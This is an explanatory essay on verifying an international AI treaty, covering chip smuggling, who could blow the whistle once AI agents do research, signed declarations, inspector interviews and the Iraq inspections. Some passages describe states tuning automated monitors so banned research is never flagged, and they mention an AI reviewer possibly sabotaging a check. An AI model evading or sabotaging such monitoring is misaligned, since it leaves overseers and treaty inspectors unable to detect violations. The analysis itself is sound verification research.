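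Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of it has been detected, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. That helps a prosecutor more than a treaty inspector, since a state may already have trained a prohibited model by the time those deals are discovered.

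### Could AI do the paperwork?

AI systems can draft purchase contracts, match invoices to deliveries and fill in customs forms. If they take over most of this work, inspectors will have fewer clerks to interview, but they won't necessarily lose the evidence, because an invoice in a server maker's files is just as useful if software wrote it. Automation should hinder inspectors less here than in research, where much of what they want to know is in people's heads.

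Some of the judgement could disappear, though. An employee may notice that a company with no datacenter has ordered thousands of servers. An AI system could notice this too, and it could check every order. But managers decide what the system looks for and who sees its warnings, so an executive could change its settings to protect a large customer. A human compliance officer who has been overruled may tell an inspector, particularly if there is a reward.

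The law still requires some people to take responsibility. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and its audit firm must name the partner in charge of the audit. Banks must appoint someone to oversee their controls against money laundering, including know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and whether its transactions make sense. Customs rules are less demanding. Software can submit an export declaration, but the exporter is still liable for false information.

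These duties protect only a few jobs at each company, and, as with the approval of training runs, people can sign without understanding what they sign. A bank with thousands of compliance staff could eventually obey the law with far fewer. The bank's independence from the inspected state matters more to an inspector than the size of its staff.

Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring a treaty by requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing the banks' reports with customs data. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Shell companies can defeat this monitoring by making a purchase look ordinary, and a state-owned bank could ignore the rule.

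Audits also involve physical checks that are difficult to automate completely. An auditor may have to visit a warehouse to confirm that the equipment exists, which is why the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly needed dummy servers. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed the dummies, but an auditor who asked to see a few randomly chosen servers run a calculation would have had a much better chance of detecting them.

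## What could each of these people report about a violation?

The useful information a person can report depends on how the state is cheating. A loan officer may have the record that exposes a secret chip purchase, but knows nothing about the misuse of chips the state bought openly years ago. Baker and colleagues divide violations into three types and list the staff who would know about each. Their lists date from July 2025 and still rely heavily on researchers and engineers.

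### Three ways to break an agreement

In a false declaration about a known run, the state discloses the run to the inspecting body but misdescribes it, for example by reporting only a tenth of the computation. In an undeclared use of a declared datacenter, inspectors know about the chips but not about everything they are used for. A hidden cluster is missing from the state's declarations. It may have its own site or occupy a concealed room in a datacenter that inspectors already visit.

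A declaration can also be accurate and describe a violation. A developer might truthfully submit training data that contains banned biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. Baker and colleagues group this with false declarations. The inspector would already have the evidence, and an insider could tell them where to look.

The whistleblower article of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would protect people who report concealed chips, undeclared datacenters, prohibited training or research, or falsified declarations. It also covers violations that a state has only planned or attempted, so a witness could report them before the chips were running.

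Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the type of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If a state can get what it wants by misusing declared chips with the help of five people, then having hundreds of people who could expose a hidden cluster offers little protection.

### Who is left without the researchers?

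The middle column below summarises lists by Baker and colleagues. The last column leaves out everyone whose job is AI research or engineering.

| Violation | Staff who would know | Left without researchers and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a known run | Researchers and engineers on the run; officials; specialists who defeat the technical checks | Officials |
| Undeclared use of a declared datacenter | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work that the state alters as cover; officials; specialists who defeat the technical checks; staff who oversee or manage the cluster | Officials; cluster staff |
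| Hidden cluster | Researchers and engineers; officials; staff who divert chips or break locks on them; builders, maintenance staff and guards; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; staff who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff | Everyone except the researchers and engineers |

"Officials" here means the people who discuss, order or coordinate the violation, including company executives, senior advisers and lower-level managers as well as people in government. They are the only group left who could report a false declaration, and they have the most to lose by talking.

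Even if AI systems could write software that fools an inspector's monitoring tools, a state that wanted to tamper with the hardware might still need human accomplices inside the datacenter or the chip factory. It would probably also need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and that perhaps a handful of groups are very good at finding ways to attack hardware. Those groups know each other. Another academic estimated that Europe has at least 200 researchers. An inspecting body could therefore contact most of the leading specialists and give them a chance to report an approach from a government. This would become less useful if AI systems learned to find hardware flaws on their own.

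The last column overstates the role of cluster staff, because AI systems could take over much of their work. If they did, undeclared use of a declared datacenter would be another violation that only the officials could report.

The lists don't include people who supervise AI research systems, a job that has grown since Baker and colleagues wrote. A supervisor may do no research but still read what the AI systems have been working on. Whether a supervisor can replace the missing researchers as a witness depends on how the state organises the violation.

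### A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a state would have difficulty concealing a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that inspectors could not rule one out.

Only a few people need to know that the cluster violates the treaty. They include the leaders who ordered it, the officials who obtained the chips without recording them, and whoever left the site off the state's declaration. A careful government might keep this group to about a dozen.

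Many more people would know that the site exists. Builders would know how much cooling they had installed, power staff would know the load, and technicians could count the racks. Suppliers would have a delivery address and perhaps a false explanation of what the equipment was for. None of them would need to understand AI research to be useful. They would not know whether the state had declared the site, but a guard who could check the list of declared sites might discover the violation from the address alone.

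Staff at other AI companies and declared datacenters would probably see nothing, unless the state took the chips from a declared site, where technicians would notice that racks were missing. If the state built the cluster into a declared site, the construction crew would know about the extra room. Nuclear inspectors already visit some facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at datacenters.

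Attempts to hide the building can create more witnesses. A state that wanted to put its cluster underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects. Baker and colleagues expect building underground or disguising the site as another kind of facility to cost more and require more accomplices than building in the open.

The state could also divide the cluster into 100 sites with 1,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a datacenter with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while one with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. They cite an image classifier that found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, but the cooling explanation is plausible.

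Dividing the cluster would make it harder to see from above but could increase the number of people involved. If it takes five guards to keep one on duty at each site's gate around the clock, 100 sites would need 500 guards. The state could avoid most of this increase by using military bases that already have guards. Soldiers there might notice new equipment in a locked building, but they would have little reason to connect it with an AI treaty.

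### Banned research on declared chips

Now suppose the state declares all 100,000 chips and reports using them to answer customers' questions, but secretly lets AI agents use 1% of them for banned research. If half of those 1,000 chips ran the agents, the other 500 could run about 60 experiments at once on eight chips each. Eight chips would have been enough for around half of the past innovations in the analysis Scher cites.

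This would be an undeclared use of a declared datacenter. If the state described the agents' work as customer service, its declaration would also be false.

Most of the witnesses from the hidden-cluster example would have nothing to report. The suppliers sold the chips openly, the banks financed a real datacenter, and the builders put it where the state said it was. Technicians would see the declared number of racks, and power staff would see roughly the expected load. Their honest answers would all support the state's account, so an inspector who interviewed 300 of them would learn almost nothing about the research.

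Only two or three people might have to know about a violation. One would order the research, and another would give the agents their goal and access to the chips. A third might have to undo any training that made the agents refuse to do the research.

A few other people might notice something odd:

- An approver might receive a request for computing time with a vague or unlikely purpose. But 1,000 chips could fit within an existing budget, so the agents might not need new approval.
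- A cluster administrator might see that one account had kept 1,000 chips busy for months without serving any customers.
- A supervisor might read a transcript in which an agent designed or discussed a banned experiment. This would be the most direct evidence that anyone outside the conspiracy could see.

The state could keep supervisors from seeing such transcripts. If automated systems chose which cases reached a person, as they do at Anthropic, the state could adjust those systems so that they never flagged the banned research, and the supervisors would go on reading harmless cases.

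Technical monitoring might miss the research too. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for uses that involve thousands of chips over several months. They warn that small deployments could fall within power sensors' margin of error, and that they need too few people for personnel-based monitoring to be reliable. They have more confidence in security features inside the chips and in devices that intercept data passing between them, but important parts of both still need development.

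The best opportunity for a witness may come when the research succeeds. Scher reports that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in larger ones, and that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. The state would therefore need to run bigger tests before it could rely on its results. These tests would take chips away from other users and might exceed the existing budget, so an approver or a team that lost computing time would have reason to ask questions.

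The two examples give the remaining staff very different things to report.

| People | Hidden cluster | Banned research on declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who order the violation | Must know | Must know |
| Approvers of computing time | Know about the cluster if they allocate its chips | Might notice an unlikely purpose |
| Cluster administrators | Know the cluster's size and workload | Might notice unexplained jobs |
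| Supervisors of AI systems | Might see banned work | Might see banned work |
| Technicians and guards | Know the site, but perhaps not that it is undeclared | See nothing unusual |
| Builders and power staff | Know the site's size or load, but perhaps not its purpose | See nothing unusual |
| Buyers, suppliers and finance staff | Some must know; others might notice a false customer or purpose | See nothing unusual |

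Builders and buyers therefore can't replace the researchers as witnesses to every violation. As potential witnesses, they make it harder to build a cluster in secret, which gives a state more reason to misuse chips it has declared.

### What happens when only 20 people know?

The first section's calculation, repeated with a yearly rate, illustrates how much the chance of a violation being exposed depends on the number of people who know about it. The rates are again invented. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others.

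If 500 people know about a violation and each has about a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92% a year. With 20 people, it is about 10%. For 20 people to reach 92%, each would need about a 12% chance of reporting, roughly 24 times as high.

There is little evidence about the true rate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how often participants expose a secret, based on three cases that had come to light: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 0.0004% per person per year for PRISM to 0.025% for the FBI case. The 0.5% assumed here is about 20 times his highest estimate. At 0.025%, even 500 informed people would give only about a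 12% chance of exposure each year.

Grimes meant his estimates as lower bounds, however, and they are very low because he counted people so broadly. For PRISM he used the NSA's total staff of 30,000, though he acknowledged that far fewer would have known about the programme. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, although the hair analysis scandal involved 28 agents. Using 28 instead of 500 in his formula raises the estimate to about 0.44% a year, close to the assumed rate. But 28 is probably too few, because the problems extended beyond hair analysis.

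The choice of cases also biases the estimates upwards. Grimes could study only exposed secrets, and people involved in secrets that have lasted may be much less likely to talk. For a state that picks its staff for loyalty, 0.5% is probably too high.

An inspector who counts the whole payroll in such a calculation will overestimate the chance of exposure. For example, only 20 of 5,000 employees might know about the banned research. If the inspector assumes a fixed chance per person and counts all 5,000, exposure will look almost certain, when the real chance is about 10%. Grimes also counted too many people, but he started from a known leak, so his mistake had the opposite effect and made each participant look more discreet. At a hidden cluster, the hundreds of technicians and guards should count only if they can find out that the site is undeclared.

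The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely among colleagues. Suppose the 500 informed people worked in 50 teams of ten, and each team either talked or stayed silent together. If each team had a 0.5% chance of talking, the chance of exposure would fall from 92% to about 22%. A team might stay silent together because its members share a loyal manager, or because they all conclude from one another's silence that nothing is wrong.

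A government can also influence all 20 people at once by threatening their families or doubling their pay. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Either the threats or the higher pay would give every member more to lose.

An amnesty, a frightening accident or the approaching fall of a government might instead make all 20 people more willing to talk in the same year. If each person's chance of talking rose to 12% for that year, the group would be as likely to expose the secret as the original 500. Reports may therefore arrive in bursts, after years in which inspectors hear nothing.

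A person's likelihood of revealing a secret may also change over time. In the version of the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it next year as someone who has just learned it. Real participants may grow used to the secret, or they may retire and feel free to talk, and the model can't show which is more common.

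### Which checks still depend on people?

Scher lists 28 methods for verifying restrictions on AI research, grouped by target. The table below keeps his groups and also sorts the methods by how much they depend on people in the inspected state. The sorting involves some judgement, since most of the methods need human help somewhere.

| Target | Needs people to question, persuade or watch | Uses people and other evidence | Works mainly on code, documents, models or chips |
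|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; sting operations; leaders' emphasis on compliance | Intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; search warrants | None |
| Declared organisations | Compliance statements signed by several staff; researcher education; employee-monitoring software; controlled workplaces | Resident auditors | AI-assisted code review; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; registration of research plans; review before publication; recordkeeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI capability |
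| Use of declared chips | None | None | Review of training methods; monitoring of what AI models produce; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; limits on which models can run |
| Spread of dangerous technology | None | None | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |

Nine of the 28 mechanisms need people in the inspected state, and another four use them alongside other evidence. All eight mechanisms for finding covert projects are among these 13. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find such projects. For declared organisations, he thinks the best methods would be automated, such as having AI review code and monitor what other AI systems write.

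This division suits the two examples fairly well. Builders, buyers and technicians could help expose a hidden cluster, which automated monitoring can't reach because nobody has declared the chips. Most staff know nothing about banned research on declared chips, but automated monitoring could help find it. Automated monitoring isn't ready to replace human witnesses, though. Scher warns that users could disguise banned work to get it past the monitoring, and that inspectors would struggle to prove that the right review had happened every time. An AI reviewer might also try to sabotage the check.

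Automation would affect the nine people-based mechanisms unevenly. Software that monitors researchers' work computers would find little if AI agents did the research elsewhere, and a controlled workplace without personal phones would be of little use if few researchers worked there. Interviews would still be useful because Scher proposes questioning officials as well as researchers. Sting operations, in which investigators pretend to run a secret project, could no longer catch many researchers willing to join, but they could still catch chip owners willing to sell or rent their chips.

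Search warrants may remain more effective when AI does the research. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. AI agents would probably leave one too, in logs and messages, although a state could delete those more easily than it could make a researcher forget.

Scher is most concerned about secret datacenters. He argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until AI systems become good enough at the work, and only computing power after that. Even then, a secret datacenter would still need people to order the project, obtain the chips and install them, but one with 1,000 chips might need only a few dozen people for those jobs. A small hidden cluster run by AI agents would therefore avoid both the researchers who might recognise banned work and the automated monitoring at declared sites.

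Such a project would still risk exposure if its ideas needed large-scale testing. The biggest clusters would probably be declared, so Scher proposes that inspectors review the training done on them for unfamiliar methods. A state that used its secret discoveries there would have to explain where they came from, and an approver who saw an unfamiliar method with no record of earlier experiments could report it. The state could avoid this review by building a much larger hidden cluster, but it would then need many more builders, suppliers and power staff.

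## How would interviews and signed declarations work?

After automation, each remaining staff member would know only part of what happens in an AI project. An inspector can ask them to describe that part in a signed declaration, which commits a named person to one version of events. The inspector can later interview them to test that version against other people's memories and against records.

### What each person would sign

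Most proposals describe declarations by a state or a company. Scher adds statements by individual employees. Organisations that could easily do banned research would periodically submit them from at least five people in different divisions, each asserting that no such research is under way or planned. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

A statement that broad is also weak because few employees would know whether it's true. A site manager can't vouch for what AI agents are researching, and could later say truthfully that nobody told him. Declarations would be more useful if people stated only what their jobs allow them to check, using figures that someone else also has to report. No published proposal sets out such declarations for the staff who would remain after automation, so the table below is a suggestion.

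| Signatory | What they would state each quarter | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Approver of training runs | Purpose, dates and computing time of every approved run; any run found that nobody had approved | Job logs; the site manager's dates |
| Site manager | Number and type of chips; periods when they were idle; equipment moved or replaced; everyone with an access badge | Technicians' accounts; delivery records; cameras |
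| Power supplier | Electricity or fuel delivered each month; highest load; new connections | Meter readings; the site manager's idle periods |
| Finance officer | Chips bought, rented or sold; payments for sites and power | Sellers' invoices; bank records |

The overlap between the forms matters more than any single answer. If the approver reports that a run used 4,000 chips throughout March and the site manager reports the same chips as idle, one of them is wrong. Several people would therefore have to sign matching false figures to support a false story, and anyone who took over one of their jobs would have to decide whether to keep repeating those figures.

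Declarations should also let the people signing them say what they don't know. An approver who has given an AI system a monthly budget of computing time should say so, and not vouch for runs that no person reviewed.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which every statement is true, and a complete one, which also leaves nothing out. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked that declarations were correct, by measuring the nuclear material that states had reported. Iraq passed these checks, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at a site they had visited regularly.

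The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that its board approved in 1997. Besides reporting its nuclear material, a state that accepts the Protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, exports of that equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Under the Protocol, they are to look for inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes more centrifuge parts than the declared plants could use, rather than verify everything mechanically.

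North Korea's first declaration shows how inspectors can discover that a declaration is incomplete without finding what was left out. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples from the equipment pointed to several operations in different years. The declaration was therefore incomplete, and North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted, but inspectors couldn't tell from the samples how much more.

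Completeness is the harder problem for AI as well. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford AI governance initiative, July 2025) that a state can give a convincing account of what a particular team does, but will struggle to prove that no other team exists. The report recommends building verification around declared sites and people while searching separately for omissions. It also notes that inspectors have an advantage with computing power because it is finite, so the more of the known chips' time they can account for, the less remains for a violation.

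The accounting would have to be very precise, though. Suppose inspectors can explain 97% of the work done by 100,000 H100 chips. The unexplained 3% equals the output of 3,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten days under the assumptions used earlier. The method also fails if the state has chips the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors can test some declarations without new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a declared activity makes sense for the organisation. They give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing time on weather simulations. The draft treaty would go further by letting its technical body rerun declared work to see whether the results match.

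### Does a personal signature change behaviour?

The closest precedent for personal declarations is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's reports. They state that they have read the report, know of no materially false statement in it, and have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20.

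Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies changed how they made their profits look better. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers had increasingly done this by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. After 2002 they did this less and relied more on business decisions with a similar effect, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't separate the effect of certification from that of the scandals or the Act's other rules, so it is weak evidence about signatures. Still, declarations could lead to a similar shift. If people have to sign that no run exceeded a limit, a state may split its work into runs that each fall just below it. A declaration that also covered total computing time would be harder to evade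 this way.

In the fraud at HealthSouth, an American hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, the requirement to certify the accounts put the most pressure on the executive who couldn't claim ignorance of the figures. Weston Smith, the chief financial officer, testified that in August 2002 he threatened to resign rather than certify false accounts under the new law. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, persuaded him to sign. Seven months later Smith went to the authorities, and he pleaded guilty. Scrushy had also signed, but he said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A political leader who signs an AI declaration could use the same defence, which is a reason to get signatures from people closer to the work.

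Small changes to the form probably won't help much. A well-known experiment published in 2012 suggested that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments, including one by the original researchers, did not find the effect. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

Under a treaty, a government that orders a false declaration won't prosecute the person who signs it, a problem that company law mostly avoids. The threat of prison would deter a company from cheating without its government's knowledge, and might deter a supplier in another country. But an official following orders would only have to worry about being prosecuted by a future government.

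Signatures could still be somewhat useful against a government. They increase the number of people who must knowingly lie, and they give a careful finance officer a reason to ask what a payment was for. An inspector can also notice when someone refuses to sign, or when a state replaces an approver a week before the form is due. People change jobs for ordinary reasons, so the inspector should interview both the old and new approvers before drawing conclusions.

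### Choosing whom to interview

Before interviewing anyone, inspectors need a reliable list of staff, because a state could leave people off the list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their job requires, and comparing the number of staff with what is normal for that kind of work. They add that an impostor could expose the deception.

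Automation weakens the last of these checks because there is no longer a normal staff count for inspectors to compare against. If a state says that three people run a cluster that would have needed 20 in 2024, AI may have replaced the other 17, or the state may be hiding them. Inspectors could ask the three how they divide a week's work and compare their answers with the badge records and computer accounts in use at the site.

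Inspectors can interview all the leaders, approvers and finance officers because there are few of them. For larger groups, they need to select people at random. Suppose 300 people work at a site and six of them saw someone remove racks of chips. Inspectors who interview 30 people at random have about a 47% chance of reaching at least one of the six, and interviewing 60 raises the chance to about 74%. If only two people saw it, 30 interviews have only about a 19% chance of reaching either of them. Random selection therefore works best for events that many people witnessed. It also protects the people chosen, since an invitation doesn't imply that anyone has named or suspects them.

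### The room and the questions

As Scher notes, one major arms control treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, already gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at a facility. But a representative of the inspected state is present and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspectors insist, they put the question to the state in writing. They can record a refusal in their report, but they can't compel an answer.

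These rules protect secrets but discourage candor, because few people will contradict their government in front of its representative. Interviews would be more private in an office that the inspecting body controls, close enough to the workplace for a short visit. The inspected state would want to know that nobody there is pressing its engineers for trade secrets. If the two sides had agreed limits on the questions, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the state could learn from its own employees whether an inspector had gone too far. But if managers can ask what the inspector said, they can also ask what the employee said, so employees could still fear being questioned afterwards, even if the interview itself was private.

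An inspector can check a secret declaration without seeing it. In another of Baker and colleagues' designs, the state loads a file of selected claims, such as how it divided computing time between projects, onto a computer. An employee reads the claims about their own work while a representative of each side sits where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The employee then tells the inspector whether the claims are accurate. The inspector also takes away a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, to check whether the state has given a different version elsewhere.

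Within the agreed limits, Wasil and colleagues favour semi-structured interviews, in which interviewers ask everyone the same prepared questions and can follow up on the answers. The shared questions make the accounts easy to compare, and the follow-ups bring out details that nobody rehearsed.

Asking for those details is the best available defense against coaching. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people about a lunch, questioning each person separately. Some pairs had eaten together in a restaurant, and the others had only agreed to say they had. The liars' answers matched well on questions they had expected, but less well when the interviewer asked about the layout of the room or told them to draw it. From these answers the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the pairs. The volunteers had little at stake and little time to prepare,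 whereas a state could rehearse its staff for months inside the real building.

Even 80% accuracy would produce many false accusations if violations are rare. The US National Research Council made this point about polygraphs in a 2003 review, which found no good evidence that they are reliable for screening staff. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also fail 1,598 innocent people. Scher thinks such weak signals could still help inspectors decide where to look next, but they should not count as proof.

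### A technician and an idle datacenter

Suppose a declared datacenter contains 4,000 H100 chips, and the site manager has signed a statement that all of them were off from 3 to 16 March while contractors replaced the cooling pumps. At the rate assumed earlier, 4,000 chips need about seven days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so if the statement is false, those 14 days could hide a prohibited run.

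In April the inspectors interview a random sample of technicians. They ask one of them to describe an ordinary recent night shift, and he says he replaced two optical transceivers on 9 March because the monitoring software had reported errors on those links. The software couldn't have reported those errors if the machines on those links had been switched off.

The inspectors shouldn't point this out yet, because the technician might get into trouble and the managers could agree on an explanation. They first ask two of his colleagues the same general question. Then they request the spare parts record and the shift roster for the whole quarter, so that nobody can tell which night interests them. The roster confirms that he worked that night, and the parts record shows that someone took two transceivers from the store.

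There could be an innocent reason. The contractors may have finished early, and the operator may have switched the servers on to test the new pumps. The power supplier's declaration can help here. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the computers draw 6 megawatts when busy. If lights, security and other building systems draw another 0.5 megawatts, and leaving out the cooling, the 14 days would have used roughly these amounts of electricity:

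| What happened | Electricity used |
|---|---|
| Chips off throughout | 170 megawatt-hours |
| Two-day test at full load | 460 megawatt-hours |
| Full load throughout | 2,200 megawatt-hours |

If the bill shows 460 megawatt-hours, the site manager probably made a careless statement and should correct it. A bill for 2,200 would show that the claim that the chips were idle was false, but not what they had been doing, so the inspectors would next ask for the job logs and interview the approver. They should also check whether the finance officer paid the pump contractor. If not, someone may have invented the repair as cover.

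A state could forge the roster and the bill once it knew what the technician had said. Scher mentions a partial defence, a cryptographically signed ledger in which an organisation records its software code for later audit. If operators had to record rosters and meter readings the same way every day, they couldn't change old entries without detection. They could still enter false readings at the time, but they would have to know in advance which ones the inspectors would check.

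The technician's evidence in this example is useful because the site manager made a specific claim that a night's repair work could contradict. The technician knows nothing about AI research and has no access to trade secrets. He doesn't mean to expose anything and may never learn that he did.

### The interviews in Iraq, 2002–2003

The UN inspections before the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the best-known test of interviews under pressure. Security Council Resolution 1441, of November 2002, gave inspectors the right to interview anyone, including officials, in private and where the inspectors chose, and to take people and their families out of the country. The IAEA and UNMOVIC used these powers. UNMOVIC had replaced UNSCOM and covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

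UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had trouble with Iraq's staff list almost immediately. Iraq named about 400 people who had worked on its past programmes in UNMOVIC's fields, but UNSCOM had interviewed or otherwise learned of more than 3,500 in the 1990s. After Blix complained, Iraq added about 80 names. Without the older records, UNMOVIC would have had little basis for objecting. Inspectors of AI projects would have no such records unless someone starts collecting them before automation reduces the staff.

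At first, almost nobody in Iraq would talk to inspectors privately. By 27 January 2003, UNMOVIC had invited 11 people to private interviews in Baghdad. All of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of the government directorate that dealt with the inspectors. The IAEA held some interviews without official observers, known as minders, but the interviewees recorded the conversations and kept the tapes. Blix suggested that people might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. If so, they wanted the minder or tape as protection from their own government.

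Iraq then came under more pressure to cooperate, and more people began to accept private interviews. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The IAEA had held two interviews in ten days without minders or tapes. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, just before the invasion.

The United States pressed for interviews abroad, but none took place. Blix was reluctant and said his organisation would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. Even if a scientist's spouse and children had left too, parents and cousins would have remained in Iraq. One physicist, Faleh Hassan, publicly accused an inspector of offering to get him out of the country by arranging medical treatment for his wife. By March, though, Blix intended to request interviews abroad because he doubted that people could speak freely inside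 Iraq.

The interviews were most useful when combined with documents. The United States had claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The IAEA questioned the Iraqis involved and compared their accounts with design papers, purchase records and the minutes of committee meetings. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March that the evidence gave a coherent picture of a project to make rockets. American investigators reached the same conclusion after the war.

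Iraq also gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix called the list useful, because the lack of evidence for that destruction was a main reason to suspect the weapons still existed. The inspections ended before UNMOVIC could make full use of the list.

Many observers took the refusals to speak privately as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so most of the people who had denied having them were probably telling the truth. They had good reason to fear their government whether or not it had anything to hide. Such a refusal is therefore poor evidence of a violation.

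Privacy was also optional for the Iraqi interviewees, so choosing it could look disloyal. A treaty could avoid this by requiring every interview to be private, unrecorded and the same length, so that nobody would stand out by agreeing to the inspectors' terms.

### What the draft treaty provides

Few proposals for an AI agreement describe interviews in legal language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, is one that does. Its article on verifying research restrictions lists interviews as one method the treaty's technical body could use. The interviewees would be researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could oversee them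 to prevent misconduct.

The draft's commentary compares this with the Additional Protocol, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. IAEA inspectors may talk to a site's operators under the Protocol. However, its list of permitted activities includes taking samples and examining records but doesn't mention interviews, so it offers little legal basis for insisting on one.

Interviewing today's researchers would be manageable. The draft's commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A team that held four interviews a day for 200 days a year could complete 800, so seven teams could interview all 5,000 people annually. But once AI systems do the research, many of these people would no longer know about it. The article doesn't name approvers, site managers or finance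 officers, although its list of methods is open-ended and could include them. Elsewhere the commentary suggests that governments could find chips on their own territory by interviewing technicians who know how to build datacenters and by consulting chip sellers' records, but this wouldn't help if the government itself were hiding the chips.

If the home state oversees interviews, its officials could end up acting as the Iraqi minders did. A possible compromise would let an official watch through a window without hearing the conversation. The official could see whether the inspector threatened anyone or handed over money, but couldn't tell whether the questions stayed within the agreed limits.

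The draft's information-sharing rule, which appears elsewhere in the text, is more dangerous to witnesses. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an American inspector's notes on a Chinese engineer reached that body, the Chinese government would be entitled to read them. The draft protects the identity of people who report violations in good faith, but someone who contradicted a declaration by accident might not qualify. The treaty would need to exempt interview notes from the sharing rule, or have the body receive only conclusions that can't identify a witness.

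The draft also affects what inspectors could do with a contradiction. A state that raises a concern must wait up to five days for an explanation. The other side could use that time to align its staff's stories, so inspectors should finish their interviews before giving notice. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accusing state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so each could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, although no state has requested one.

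### Can interviews work when the stakes are high?

Harack and colleagues are the most sceptical about relying on staff. They accept that interviews can give an inspector considerable confidence if the stakes are low. But if a state's security is at stake, they expect it to keep knowledgeable people away from inspectors, employ only loyal staff in sensitive jobs, and threaten anyone who might talk. A legal duty to tell the truth would change little. They also doubt that a state would agree to probing interviews, because an employee might give away military secrets by mistake.

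A state could try to reassure inspectors by showing them how it manages its staff, including recruitment, travel rules and background checks. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the state could still use loyalty tests and threats in secret. To limit the loss of secrets, they imagine an extreme arrangement for whistleblowing programmes in which each person gives only a single yes or no, and the inspecting body adds up many answers and reports the total. Even this fails if the people who know about the violation never take part.

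Two precedents give their argument some support. Inspectors in Iraq had a strong right to private interviews because the Security Council imposed it on a state facing invasion. When governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention as equals, they accepted interviews only with a state representative present.

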